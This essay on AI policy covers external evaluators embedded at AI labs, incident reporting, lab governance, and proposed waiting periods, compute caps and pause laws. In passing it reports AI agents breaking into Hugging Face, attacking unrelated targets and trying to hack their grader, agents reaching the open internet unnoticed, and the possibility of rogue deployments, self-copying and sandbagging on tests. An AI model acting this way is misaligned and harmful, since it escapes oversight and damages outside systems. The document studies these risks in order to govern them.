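A lab can use a new model in its own research long before customers see it. If that model helps build a better one, the lab's capabilities and the risks both rise without a product launch. The model may also have access to the company's code and computers, so it could do damage before outside examiners receive the finished version.

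Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior, argues that checking a model only once it is finished is too late. Its paper *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) warns that a misaligned model might run copies of itself without permission or tamper with the training of its successor. Much of the risk also depends on company procedures that testing the model can't reveal, such as whether the company monitors every internal use.

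In February and March 2026, METR studied the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concluded that these agents could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not make it very hard to stop. METR expected the danger to grow substantially within months. It published the report in May, about two months before OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

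Any company in the study could have left without METR telling the public. METR also acknowledged that its need for good working relationships with the companies affected its decisions, including which redactions it challenged.

### Anthropic's evaluators

An embedded evaluator is an outside examiner who works inside a lab with access close to an employee's. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to hosting a team of them whatever its rivals did. The team would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of training processes as well as finished models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, he made embedded evaluators one of five principles for a federal law.

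By mid-October six METR employees had started work at Anthropic. They have company equipment, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026). Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the METR employees as they would to colleagues. Anthropic doesn't pay METR, which refuses donations from AI companies and their employees and relies on funding from individuals, charities and public bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio, which works on biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators.

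METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval. This is an improvement on the terms of an earlier review, which Anthropic had the right to veto (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Anthropic can still require redactions in categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified. But Anthropic decides what falls into each category, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026).

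These narrower terms are largely untested. Anthropic was using a broader right to redact any non-public information when it removed most of METR's best evidence from the November study of Anthropic's research speed.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and some of them have close social ties to people at AI companies. An accountant with similar ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also points out that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it gives METR.

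That last objection is the most serious. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside large banks, but a bank can't dismiss its government supervisors. Anthropic could legally end METR's access at any time, although doing so would be embarrassing. Giving evaluators legal authority would help, but it wouldn't be enough. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, the Federal Reserve's own review found that its supervisors had identified weaknesses at the bank but had not made it fix them quickly enough. Anthropic has set itself a deadline of December 15 to propose how governments could support evaluators' funding, access and independence.

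Evaluators also lack agreed standards. An accountant checks a company's books against established rules, but nobody has a settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) therefore argues that it is too early to talk of "auditing" and that the underlying evidence should be made public. Anthropic replies that publishing some of it would help criminals or competitors. Showing the redacted parts to government experts would partly address both concerns, though outside researchers still couldn't check the conclusions.

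### OpenAI's evaluators

On September 12, Altman promised that OpenAI would also give outside evaluators employee-like access. Nine weeks later, the company announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
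|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people, ongoing | Six people for four months | Approved staff for six weeks from early December |
| What they can examine | Internal tools, much as Anthropic's risk teams can | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems | A handful of models, including at least one unreleased; selected tests and safety documents |
| Limits on publishing | Redactions in set categories | Redactions of confidential information; extra limits on what staff tell them | Redactions of non-public information; nothing about unreleased models |

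METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards, and can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire will study what happens inside models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, says Goodfire's work looks more like contract work. He welcomes the program overall, since nobody forced OpenAI to start it, but thinks it falls short of Altman's promise.

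Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). None can read Slack, the messaging system where staff discuss their work. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, Apollo must tell OpenAI before they have a substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

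The rules on employee conversations limit what Apollo can publish in a dispute. If an engineer told Apollo that managers had ignored a safety warning, Apollo could publish the claim only after OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo established it independently. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The New York Times reported in September that OpenAI executives had dismissed such warnings. Under these terms, an evaluator could have known about the warnings for months and been unable to tell the public.

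Transluce faces a similar problem. Unreleased models are the main reason to put evaluators inside a lab, but Transluce can't publish results about them. Its unredacted findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI.

Apollo's project does have one feature that other evaluators could copy. It will test four definite claims:

- training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' controls;
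- demanding tests do not provoke subversion;
- models have not attempted it during internal use;
- the reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable.

One documented attempt would disprove the third claim, so the evaluators have something to check. This partly answers Cotra's worry about the lack of standards.

### Reports on capability and computing power

A company can also report in writing on what its models do inside the company. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report shows both the value and the weakness of such reports. The public version said AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, found that the private version was less definite, with a central estimate just below two and a statement that a speed-up of more than two was plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's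 indicators.

The difference between "not yet two" and "about two" mattered because Anthropic's voluntary safety policy sets a threshold at two. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that Anthropic counts progress as dramatically accelerated if it is twice as fast as before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the cause. In its prospectus, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, thought the company had already crossed it.

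METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had crossed the company's early warning threshold. The public learned this in November because METR had read the private report. This is the best evidence so far that embedded evaluators can tell the public something that would not appear in the company's own publications.

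Besides descriptions, governments could ask for figures on how much computing power goes to training, experiments, internal agents and customers, and on how many agents work without supervision. They could then test Tadepalli's suggestion that some of Anthropic's speed-up comes from more computing power for experiments, not only from AI's help. Anthropic treats such information as commercially sensitive, so it would have to go in confidence to officials, who could check it against cloud providers' bills. A sudden shift of computing power from customers to internal agents would be a good reason to send in an examiner, though the figures wouldn't reveal whether a model was misaligned.

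### What outsiders learned in 2026

| When | What the public learned | How |
|---|---|---|
| May | Agents inside four companies could plausibly start small rogue deployments | METR's voluntary study |
| Late July | OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face | Voluntary disclosure by the two companies |
| Late August | More about how the agents had behaved | Investigations by OpenAI and METR |
| September | Jacob Coxon thought neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly | His resignation from Anthropic |
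| Late September | OpenAI executives had reportedly dismissed safety warnings | The New York Times |
| By early October | David Robinson thought OpenAI's culture was "broken" | His resignation from OpenAI |
| November | Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before | METR's study inside Anthropic |

The public learned none of this from a legally required report. In the Hugging Face case, METR's investigators had unusually good access, including thousands of logs and company laptops, but they arrived after the break-in. The agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system grading them.

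California's reporting rule did not cover the break-in. A better rule would require a report whenever a model escapes its test environment or enters somebody else's systems, even if it does no harm. Aviation regulators have long collected similar reports of near misses so that investigators can learn from them before anybody dies.

But a company can report only what it notices. Sizov links to two September TechCrunch articles about OpenAI agents that got onto the open internet, or posted users' images there, without the company's knowledge. A reporting system therefore also needs a way for victims, cloud providers and outside researchers to report incidents, and staff who can match their reports with the companies' records.

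Employees may notice a problem before anyone outside the company does. When leaving Anthropic, Coxon warned that AI could cause human extinction, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026). Robinson had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, so he was well placed to compare them with what was happening inside the company. OpenAI responded that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns...* (2026).

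Resigning from a frontier lab is good evidence of sincerity, but outsiders can't verify a claim that its culture is broken. People who stay may be just as worried about the technology. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10%, but judged current models to be low-risk. Outsiders can therefore learn more from Coxon's resignation about his confidence in the companies than about how dangerous their current models are.

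California's SB 53 protects employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. It mainly covers staff whose job is to assess or manage the most serious safety incidents. An engineer who notices a badly secured test might not qualify, and the law does not protect employees who go to a newspaper. Since the Hugging Face break-in fell below the state's threshold for a reportable incident, an employee who had warned officials beforehand could not have been sure of protection. Legislators could fix this by protecting any worker or embedded evaluator who reports a possible loss of control to a regulator in good faith, whether or not it turns out to be catastrophic.

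### Who can overrule management?

An evaluator or employee who finds a serious problem still needs someone with the power to act on it. At Anthropic, that power lies partly with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects a majority of the board. Its trustees may not directly hold company stock. Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (2026) reports that a single share, held through a company of the seven co-founders, carries 50.1% of the vote on almost all other matters. The founders lose this control if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days.

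This structure protects Anthropic from shareholders who want it to release models faster, but it protects less well against the founders. To stop a release that Amodei wanted, the trustees would have to persuade the directors or replace them, and the new directors would have to overrule or dismiss him. That could take longer than the release. The trust's power has no end date, but it can be amended.

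The directors would also have to accept the cost of a delay. If a new model were going to add 10% to Anthropic's revenue, delaying it by 60 days would cost about $1.1 billion at the third-quarter rate, and the company would still owe hundreds of billions for computing power. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which reduces their personal interest in a quick release but not the amount the company owes.

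On paper, OpenAI's safety committee has more direct authority than Anthropic's trust and is better placed to delay a particular model. Under terms the company agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware in October 2025, the committee can require safeguards or halt a release. It will also receive Transluce's full report, and evaluators can bring it complaints about access or redactions.

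OpenAI's history is less encouraging. In November 2023 its nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman, but he was back five days later, after nearly all the staff threatened to leave and investors pressed for his return. Most of the directors who had removed him then left the board. They had given no clear public explanation for the dismissal, so a committee that could cite an evaluator's findings might do better. But the OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in the company, so a long delay to a release would cost the charity money too.

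Either body could probably delay a model for a few weeks if the evidence was clear and management was already hesitant. Either one seems much less likely to hold out for months against a determined chief executive while competitors released their models. Halting a release would not necessarily stop the lab from using the model for its own research. To control the risk from internal use, directors would need to be willing to stop a training run or cut off the model's access to the lab's research systems, and the evaluators would have to reach the directors quickly.

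## Can the law slow or stop frontier development?

A lab that holds back a model alone can fall behind its competitors. A law could hold back all the labs at once, and during 2026 that idea spread from campaigners to the heads of the labs and then into a California bill. Its supporters want different kinds of limits. Pacing limits how fast frontier capabilities advance but lets development continue. A pause stops development for a while, usually until someone has shown that it is safe to continue. A ban makes it illegal to build a particular kind of AI.

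### From pausing to pacing

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published an open letter asking every lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Musk signed it, but no major lab stopped. In October 2025 the institute organized another statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be safe and the public supported it.

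Amodei thought the 2023 proposal made little sense because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. In his September 2026 essay, he wrote that the models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone in a significant way. He compared slowing down to study their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can do both, so he thinks researchers would now learn a great deal from them.

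Anthropic had moved in this direction by June, when it wrote that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. Scientific American reported that the company had in mind a global agreement, loosely modeled on treaties about intermediate-range nuclear missiles, in which all the leading labs would take part and could prove they had slowed. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told the magazine he didn't think the call was genuine.

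In July employees of several labs published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which 1,386 people have now signed. They include Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind. The signatories argued that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to slow down together. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, but did not ask for a slowdown, which probably made it easier for so many people to sign. Ilya Sutskever, who runs the lab Safe Superintelligence, added that this would work only if it was international, and that doing it badly could make things worse.

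Amodei went further on September 12. He said he wanted to slow down because AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and because the Hugging Face break-in had convinced him that more capable agents could do catastrophic damage. He wrote that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it to work on alignment.

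*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the other lab leaders endorsed the essay within nine hours. Musk wrote "Dario is right." Altman agreed on the need to pace frontier development. Hassabis thought the details needed work but the direction was correct. None of these endorsements included a number or a date, so they committed nobody to much. David Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they didn't, their call was "just another bid for regulatory capture".

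The slowdown Sacks was asking for could be legally risky if the companies did it together. American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to limit output, and Amodei had written that some kinds of coordination would need government support. But any lab can slow down alone, as Anthropic did to a small extent in November.

*Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) describes three steps by Anthropic that Amodei announced in an essay on November 30. The company postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next generation of models by at least six weeks, to January. It stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public until it had better systems for detecting misuse. It also promised to wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving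 later models. Amodei called this wait an experiment and asked Congress to require a much longer one, perhaps 60 to 90 days, of every frontier company.

### How a waiting period works

AI already helps with AI research in many routine ways, such as making chips run more efficiently or writing code to filter data. Amodei thinks the law should allow this but prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which no human is involved. A waiting period would do this by putting time between generations of models. A lab could finish a significantly more capable model, but it would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using that model to make future ones more capable. A government agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

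A safety researcher has worked out how to enforce something similar. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposes the following procedure:

1. The lab saves a version of the model and sends an auditor a hash, a short code that identifies those exact weights. The clock starts.
2. Until the wait ends, staff may use that version only for safety testing. They may go on training it, but a further-trained version needs a hash and a wait of its own.
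3. When the wait is over, they may use it for other work, including research.
4. In an emergency, the auditor may release one named version early, for instance to stop a harmful model that is already doing damage.

The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90, because some problems take longer to find. It would apply to any version substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. If the law compared each version only with the one just before it, a lab could avoid the wait by improving its model in many steps, each too small to trigger it.

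Suppose a lab finishes a better model every 60 days, starting with Model A on day 0, and must wait 90 days before using each one for research.

| Day | What happens | Newest model | Best model researchers may use | Generations behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | The wait for Model A ends | B | A | 1 |
| 120 | The lab finishes Model C | C | A | 2 |
| 150 | The wait for Model B ends | C | B | 1 |
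| 180 | The lab finishes Model D | D | B | 2 |
| 210 | The wait for Model C ends | D | C | 1 |

The research model is two generations behind half the time and one generation behind the other half. The average lag of one and a half generations equals the wait divided by the time between models. With Anthropic's 14-day wait, researchers would be one generation behind for 14 days out of every 60 and up to date for the rest.

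If AI sped up research enough for a lab to finish a model every 30 days, a 90-day wait would keep its researchers three generations behind. The rule therefore becomes stricter as progress gets faster. *How to pace the US frontier*, an August paper from AI Futures Project that suggested a nine-month wait, argues that this should make the idea acceptable to people who doubt that AI will improve itself rapidly. If the doubters are right, the older model will be nearly as useful for research as the new one, and a lab will lose very little by waiting.

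The wait would not give Amodei the year or two he wants. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how long each wait would delay two of the group's milestones:

| Waiting period | Delay to a Superhuman AI Researcher | Delay to Top-Expert-Dominating AI |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

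These are medians from wide ranges. The second row also assumes that the wait starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement, which is generous. Anthropic's postponed pretraining seems to matter even less. In Lifland's model, it delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days because research would continue in the meantime, although he thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

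Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, got a similar result for superintelligence. They explain that the delay is short because the lab continues its research with the best model it is already allowed to use, which is only slightly behind. They used the same AI Futures Project model as Lifland, so the agreement between the two results is not independent evidence. Still, if that model is even roughly right, Amodei's proposal would delay superintelligence by less than half of the shorter period he said was needed. An agency that could lengthen the wait would have to do so early and by a lot.

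Someone also has to decide what counts as research on improving future models. A new model might find a bug in the training code while doing a security check, and its advice might help an engineer design the next experiment. The AI Futures Project proposes that auditors classify what each model is doing, and thinks they could do this with some practice. Outsiders would need the kind of access that only Anthropic has so far given to METR.

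### How an R&D compute cap works

A waiting period restricts which model a lab may use for research, while an R&D compute cap restricts how much computing power the lab may use for that research, whether the researchers are people or AI agents.

A law that caps the share of chips a lab can use to develop new models would cost the lab much less than one that makes it leave those chips idle. Suppose a lab has a million chips and uses 600,000 for development and the rest to serve customers. Under a 30% cap, it would have to take 300,000 chips off training runs, experiments and research agents, but it could still earn money by renting them out or using them to serve more customers.

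If the lab then doubles its fleet to two million chips, a 30% cap allows it 600,000 for development, as many as it used before the cap. A fixed percentage therefore sets development back once, by the time the lab takes to double its fleet, and growth then resumes. To keep slowing a lab that is buying chips quickly, the government would have to lower the percentage repeatedly.

The AI Futures Project's August proposal is much stricter than 30%. Labs would use at least 70% of their computing power to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. The lab in the example would have 50,000 chips for that work, a twelfth of what it started with.

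Labs could get around such a cap in several ways. A lab could sell computing time to another company, which would use it to generate training data and sell the data back. The lab could also train on records of what its customers do. The AI Futures Project would forbid both. It also expects labs to pass off other research as safety work, since most research mixes the two, so it would make them publish whatever they do with the safety share. A lab would gain little by hiding a valuable discovery there if its competitors could read about it. But the lab might keep its best code out of its safety experiments to avoid giving it away, and the experiments would then reveal less about its real models.

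A cap slows research from the first day, while a waiting period has its largest effect later, once AI is doing most of the research. The AI Futures Project therefore favors using both. Amodei suggested a compute cap in September as one of two methods, but by November he preferred to block models that become more capable without becoming safer, according to Michael Parekh's newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero* (2026). He argued that a cap only slows a company down, whereas blocking such models rewards it for making its models safer.

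### California's SB 27

State senator Josh Becker introduced the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, SB 27, on December 7. It would impose a waiting period and an R&D compute cap on any developer that has spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research in the past 12 months and has trained a model with more than 10²⁵ operations. During the waiting period, the developer could keep training the new model, test it, sell it, or use it for safety and security. The public could therefore get a model before the lab's own researchers were free to use it, which would reverse the usual order.

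| Date | What would start |
|---|---|
| April 1, 2027 | The waiting period and the compute cap |
| July 2027 | The state emergency office's power to limit progress in other ways, or to set a minimum share of computing power for safety |
| October 1, 2028 | Independent checks on how labs report using their computing power |

The bill would also require developers to publish monthly reports on how they divide their computing power between safety, research and customers, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). Becker argues that nobody wins an AI race by creating a system that people "can neither understand nor control". Rob Bonta, the state's attorney general and one of the bill's sponsors, recently sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, White reports in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*. A companion bill, AB 1, would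 let the emergency office order a lab to suspend a model's training, use or release.

Becker has so far left blank the two most important numbers in SB 27, the length of the wait and the percentage for the cap. A 90-day wait and a 5% cap would change the industry, but a 10-day wait and a 60% cap might change almost nothing. The attorney general could ask a court to order a company to comply, and could seek a daily fine for each violation of $1 million or a percentage of global annual revenue, whichever is greater, but the bill doesn't specify that percentage either. A daily fine of $1 million would barely affect Anthropic, but one set at 1% of annual revenue would equal almost four days of revenue.

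The AI Futures Project supports the bill and advised one of its sponsors, the Secure AI Project. Even so, Lifland and colleagues estimate that it would gain "quite optimistically, a year or so", and they found serious weaknesses in the text:

- **Small models are exempt.** The waiting period and the cap apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Training methods keep improving, so a new model just under the limit may already be better than the older, larger one a lab would otherwise have to use. The lab could do its research with the small model on the day it was ready.
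- **Checking starts too late.** Nobody would independently verify the reports on computing power until 18 months after the cap began, and the regulator could not audit the labs itself in the meantime.
- **Labs choose how to measure.** A developer with several types of chip could pick the counting method, and assign chips to tasks, so that its research share looked as small as possible.
- **Others could do the research.** A startup could use a frontier lab's newest model for AI research without any wait, and the results might find their way back to the lab.

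The exemption for small models is the worst of these problems because it could defeat both mechanisms, but it is also the easiest to remove. Legislators don't need it to protect startups, since the duties apply only to developers that spend more than $1 billion. They would also need to rewrite that spending test, because it counts only spending on models above the exemption's limit. Late checking is harder to fix because few people are qualified to do it, but California could at least let the regulator demand records from the first day.

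SB 27's start date of April 2027 is ambitious. An ordinary California law passed in 2027 takes effect in January 2028, so to start in April the bill would need to pass as an urgency measure, with two-thirds of both houses. Xavier Becerra, who becomes governor in January, would also have to sign it. California added safety plans to SB 53 and passed it in one summer, but legislators could then copy much of what labs were already doing, whereas no lab has ever worked under a compute cap. Even April could be too late if Kokotajlo is right, since his median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher is May 2027.

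Several lab employees have welcomed the bill. *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on both bills, lists Jason Wolfe and Leo Gao of OpenAI among the supporters and reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind hopes Google will join them. The OpenAI employee who posts as Roon has mixed feelings because of the cap. Mowshowitz would have opposed such a bill a year earlier because he feared officials would apply it badly or too aggressively, but he now thinks the state has to take that risk.

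The companies' positions on SB 27 will be more informative than their leaders' essays have been. The bill contains a waiting period of the kind Amodei asked for, and according to Parekh's newsletter, he meant his principles to apply to state laws as well as federal ones. He could reasonably oppose the cap, but opposing the waiting period would be much harder for him to explain.

### The case for stopping

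In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares AI development to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Amodei wants to drive more slowly, but Häggström argues that a driver who doesn't know where the edge is should stop. He calculates that if AI needed six more generations to escape human control, waiting 14 days for each one would give humanity 84 extra days. He thinks a company on course to destroy the world must do whatever it can to delay that, whether or not its rivals do the same.

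The argument for a pause is strong if a dangerous threshold is close and nobody can tell where it is. Mowshowitz reports that Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. Jurkovic (2026) is more cautious but reaches a similar conclusion in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*. Jurkovic gives early 2028 as a possible median for superintelligence, and argues that if the leading lab doesn't solve alignment along the way, avoiding a catastrophe will often require a pause or very aggressive pacing within the next year. Jurkovic would lobby the labs and California first, because Congress seems unlikely to act that quickly without a disaster.

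Lifland also wants to pause AI research as soon as possible, mainly to gain time to negotiate an international agreement. He doesn't believe a year or two would be enough to learn how to align superintelligence with high confidence. If he is right, neither Amodei's waiting period nor SB 27 could make superintelligence safe on its own, though both could provide time to arrange a longer delay.

A pause is simpler to enforce than a partial slowdown. The AI Futures Project suggests requiring labs to use all their computing power to serve outside customers, which amounts to an R&D compute cap of zero. Any frontier training run would break the rule, so inspectors would not have to work out whether a run had used too many chips. Customers could keep using existing models. Labs could still prepare data for later training runs and make existing models run more efficiently, so they would have some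 progress to build on when the pause ended.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. According to *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*, an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, the bill would outlaw superintelligence and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Many people who want a pause have not endorsed this bill. Berkowitz calls Sanders's plan the more extreme alternative to what the lab leaders support.

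The list of precursors is the bill's most useful part and also its most vulnerable. If the law banned only superintelligence, officials could not enforce it until somebody had built a superintelligence, and by then it might be too late. They need earlier signs to act on, such as an AI that can do AI research without help. But current models already show early forms of many worrying abilities, so a broad list could outlaw products that millions of people use, as Reason claims in its headline. A narrow list would leave labs free to build something dangerous that the list didn't cover.

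By November Casar was prioritizing a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement. This would be easier to define because it forbids an activity rather than a level of intelligence, though lawmakers would still have to decide which uses of AI count, as they would with a waiting period. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, so such a bill could get a vote, but President Trump, who has called efforts to limit AI a "conspiracy", could veto it. California may decide sooner. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes a package, also introduced on December 7, that would put a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI.

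Amodei replies that stopping is neither feasible nor desirable. He doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, expects great benefits from it, and believes it can be built safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. That promise depends on Anthropic's judgment of its own models, and his critics distrust that judgment. His point about rivals is stronger against Häggström than against Sanders, because OpenAI and Google could carry on if Anthropic alone stopped, but a federal ban would stop all three and leave only foreign developers to worry about.

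### What would slowing down cost?

The people who want to slow AI down often give the best account of what a slowdown would sacrifice. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

About 60 million people die each year. Suppose that powerful AI would eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths. Getting it four months later, roughly the effect of a 60-day wait, would then cost two million lives. Set against that, the wait might reduce the chance that AI kills everybody. With eight billion people alive today, it would save more lives than it cost if it reduced that chance by more than:

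2 million ÷ 8 billion = 0.025%

On the same assumptions, a ten-year delay would result in 60 million deaths, so it would have to reduce the risk by more than 0.75 percentage points to be worthwhile. Hubinger, the Anthropic researcher who puts the risk of extinction within a decade above 10%, could accept even this delay if it removed a tenth of that risk. Someone who puts the total risk at 0.01%, or who thinks the labs would waste the time, should reject both the short delay and the ten-year one. The calculation shows that a short delay would be worthwhile even if it reduced the risk very slightly, but it can't settle which of these people is right.

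A short delay would probably cost the economy less than the lab leaders' forecasts suggest, because every proposal short of a broad ban lets companies keep selling existing models. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about how slowly businesses adopt AI, most firms would spend a four-month delay learning to use models they had already bought.

wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, raises a more serious possibility, that a pause might never really end. Recent progress has depended on enormous investment, which continues only while investors expect more progress. If a pause broke that expectation, the money might leave and not come back for many years. The writer considers never building superintelligence worse than a moderate risk of extinction.

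This objection applies much more to an open-ended pause than to pacing. Investors can still look forward to a product after a 90-day wait, and so far they seem untroubled. According to Parekh's newsletter, Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading on the day it announced its 14-day wait and postponed its next model. A single day's trading is weak evidence, and investors may just have judged that the steps would cost the company very little. But a legislator who wants a long pause should say what would end it, to preserve some investment and give researchers a target.

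### Who would gain?

A slowdown could also protect the companies that are already ahead. *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026), a blog post responding to Anthropic's June proposal, observes that a pause is convenient for a business earning billions of dollars, because its revenue continues while competitors stand still. Sacks's accusation of regulatory capture rests on the same idea.

Mowshowitz answers that the California bills restrict only frontier labs, so OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would be worse off than everyone else. That is true of startups, which would face neither the wait nor the cap and could catch up a little while the leaders waited.

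This answer is weaker for a large company that is behind, such as xAI or Meta. Once its spending passes $1 billion, it must obey the same limits as the leaders but doesn't have their customers. Under a 30% cap, a lab with two million chips may use 600,000 for development, but one with 500,000 chips may use only 150,000. The smaller lab can't make up the difference by putting more of its chips into research, which is how a challenger would normally try to catch up.

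Legislators could avoid this by capping the amount of computing power rather than the share, so that every large developer could use up to, say, 300,000 chips' worth for development. Buying more chips would then no longer raise anyone's limit. The largest labs would have to cut back most and would fight hardest against the rule. California would also need a standard way of counting operations, so that labs could not choose their own.

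## What should trigger the stricter rules?

Waiting periods, compute caps and mandatory tests all need a trigger, a condition that determines which developers a rule covers and when it starts to apply. AGI, which lab leaders are forecasting, would be hard to use as the trigger because each lab defines it differently, and a company facing strict rules could pick whichever definition it had not yet met.

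### The contract with an AGI clause

Microsoft and OpenAI once made AGI a term in a contract. When Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019, it received a license only to OpenAI's pre-AGI technology. OpenAI's board would decide when the company had reached AGI, using the broad definition in its charter.

That left OpenAI's board to decide when Microsoft's rights ran out. In December 2024 The Information, a technology news site, reported that the companies had also agreed to define AGI financially, as AI able to generate the maximum profits owed to OpenAI's earliest investors, about $100 billion. A court could apply that number more easily than the charter, but profit is a poor guide to danger. The financial definition might cover a popular chatbot, and it would miss a dangerous model that nobody had released.

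OpenAI and Microsoft revised their deal in October 2025 so that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032 either way, but its share of OpenAI's revenue would end once the panel verified AGI. The change took the decision away from OpenAI, which had a stake in the outcome, but the panel still had no published test to apply.

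In April 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft changed their terms again. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft now run until 2030, up to a fixed total, regardless of OpenAI's technical progress, so declaring AGI no longer affects the payments. Both companies had excellent lawyers and billions of dollars at stake, and they gave up on AGI as a trigger and used dates and a sum of money instead.

Under the original contract, OpenAI could gain by declaring AGI early and cutting Microsoft off. A law that restricted AGI would also reverse this incentive, giving OpenAI a reason to declare AGI late or never.

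### Four things a law could measure

| Trigger | What it measures | When anyone can know | How a company could avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Arithmetic operations used to train a model | Before training starts | Train more efficiently, or teach a small model to copy a large one |
| Dangerous capabilities | What a model can do in tests | Partway through training or afterwards | Test without much effort; the model may also hide an ability |
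| Automation of research | How much AI does or speeds up AI research | Usually months later, from internal records | Keep a person in the process who approves whatever the AI proposes |
| Spending or revenue | The size of the company | When the accounts are ready | Spread the work across partners or affiliates |

Compute is the only one of these that a regulator can know before the model exists. Engineers estimate it with a simple formula:

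operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

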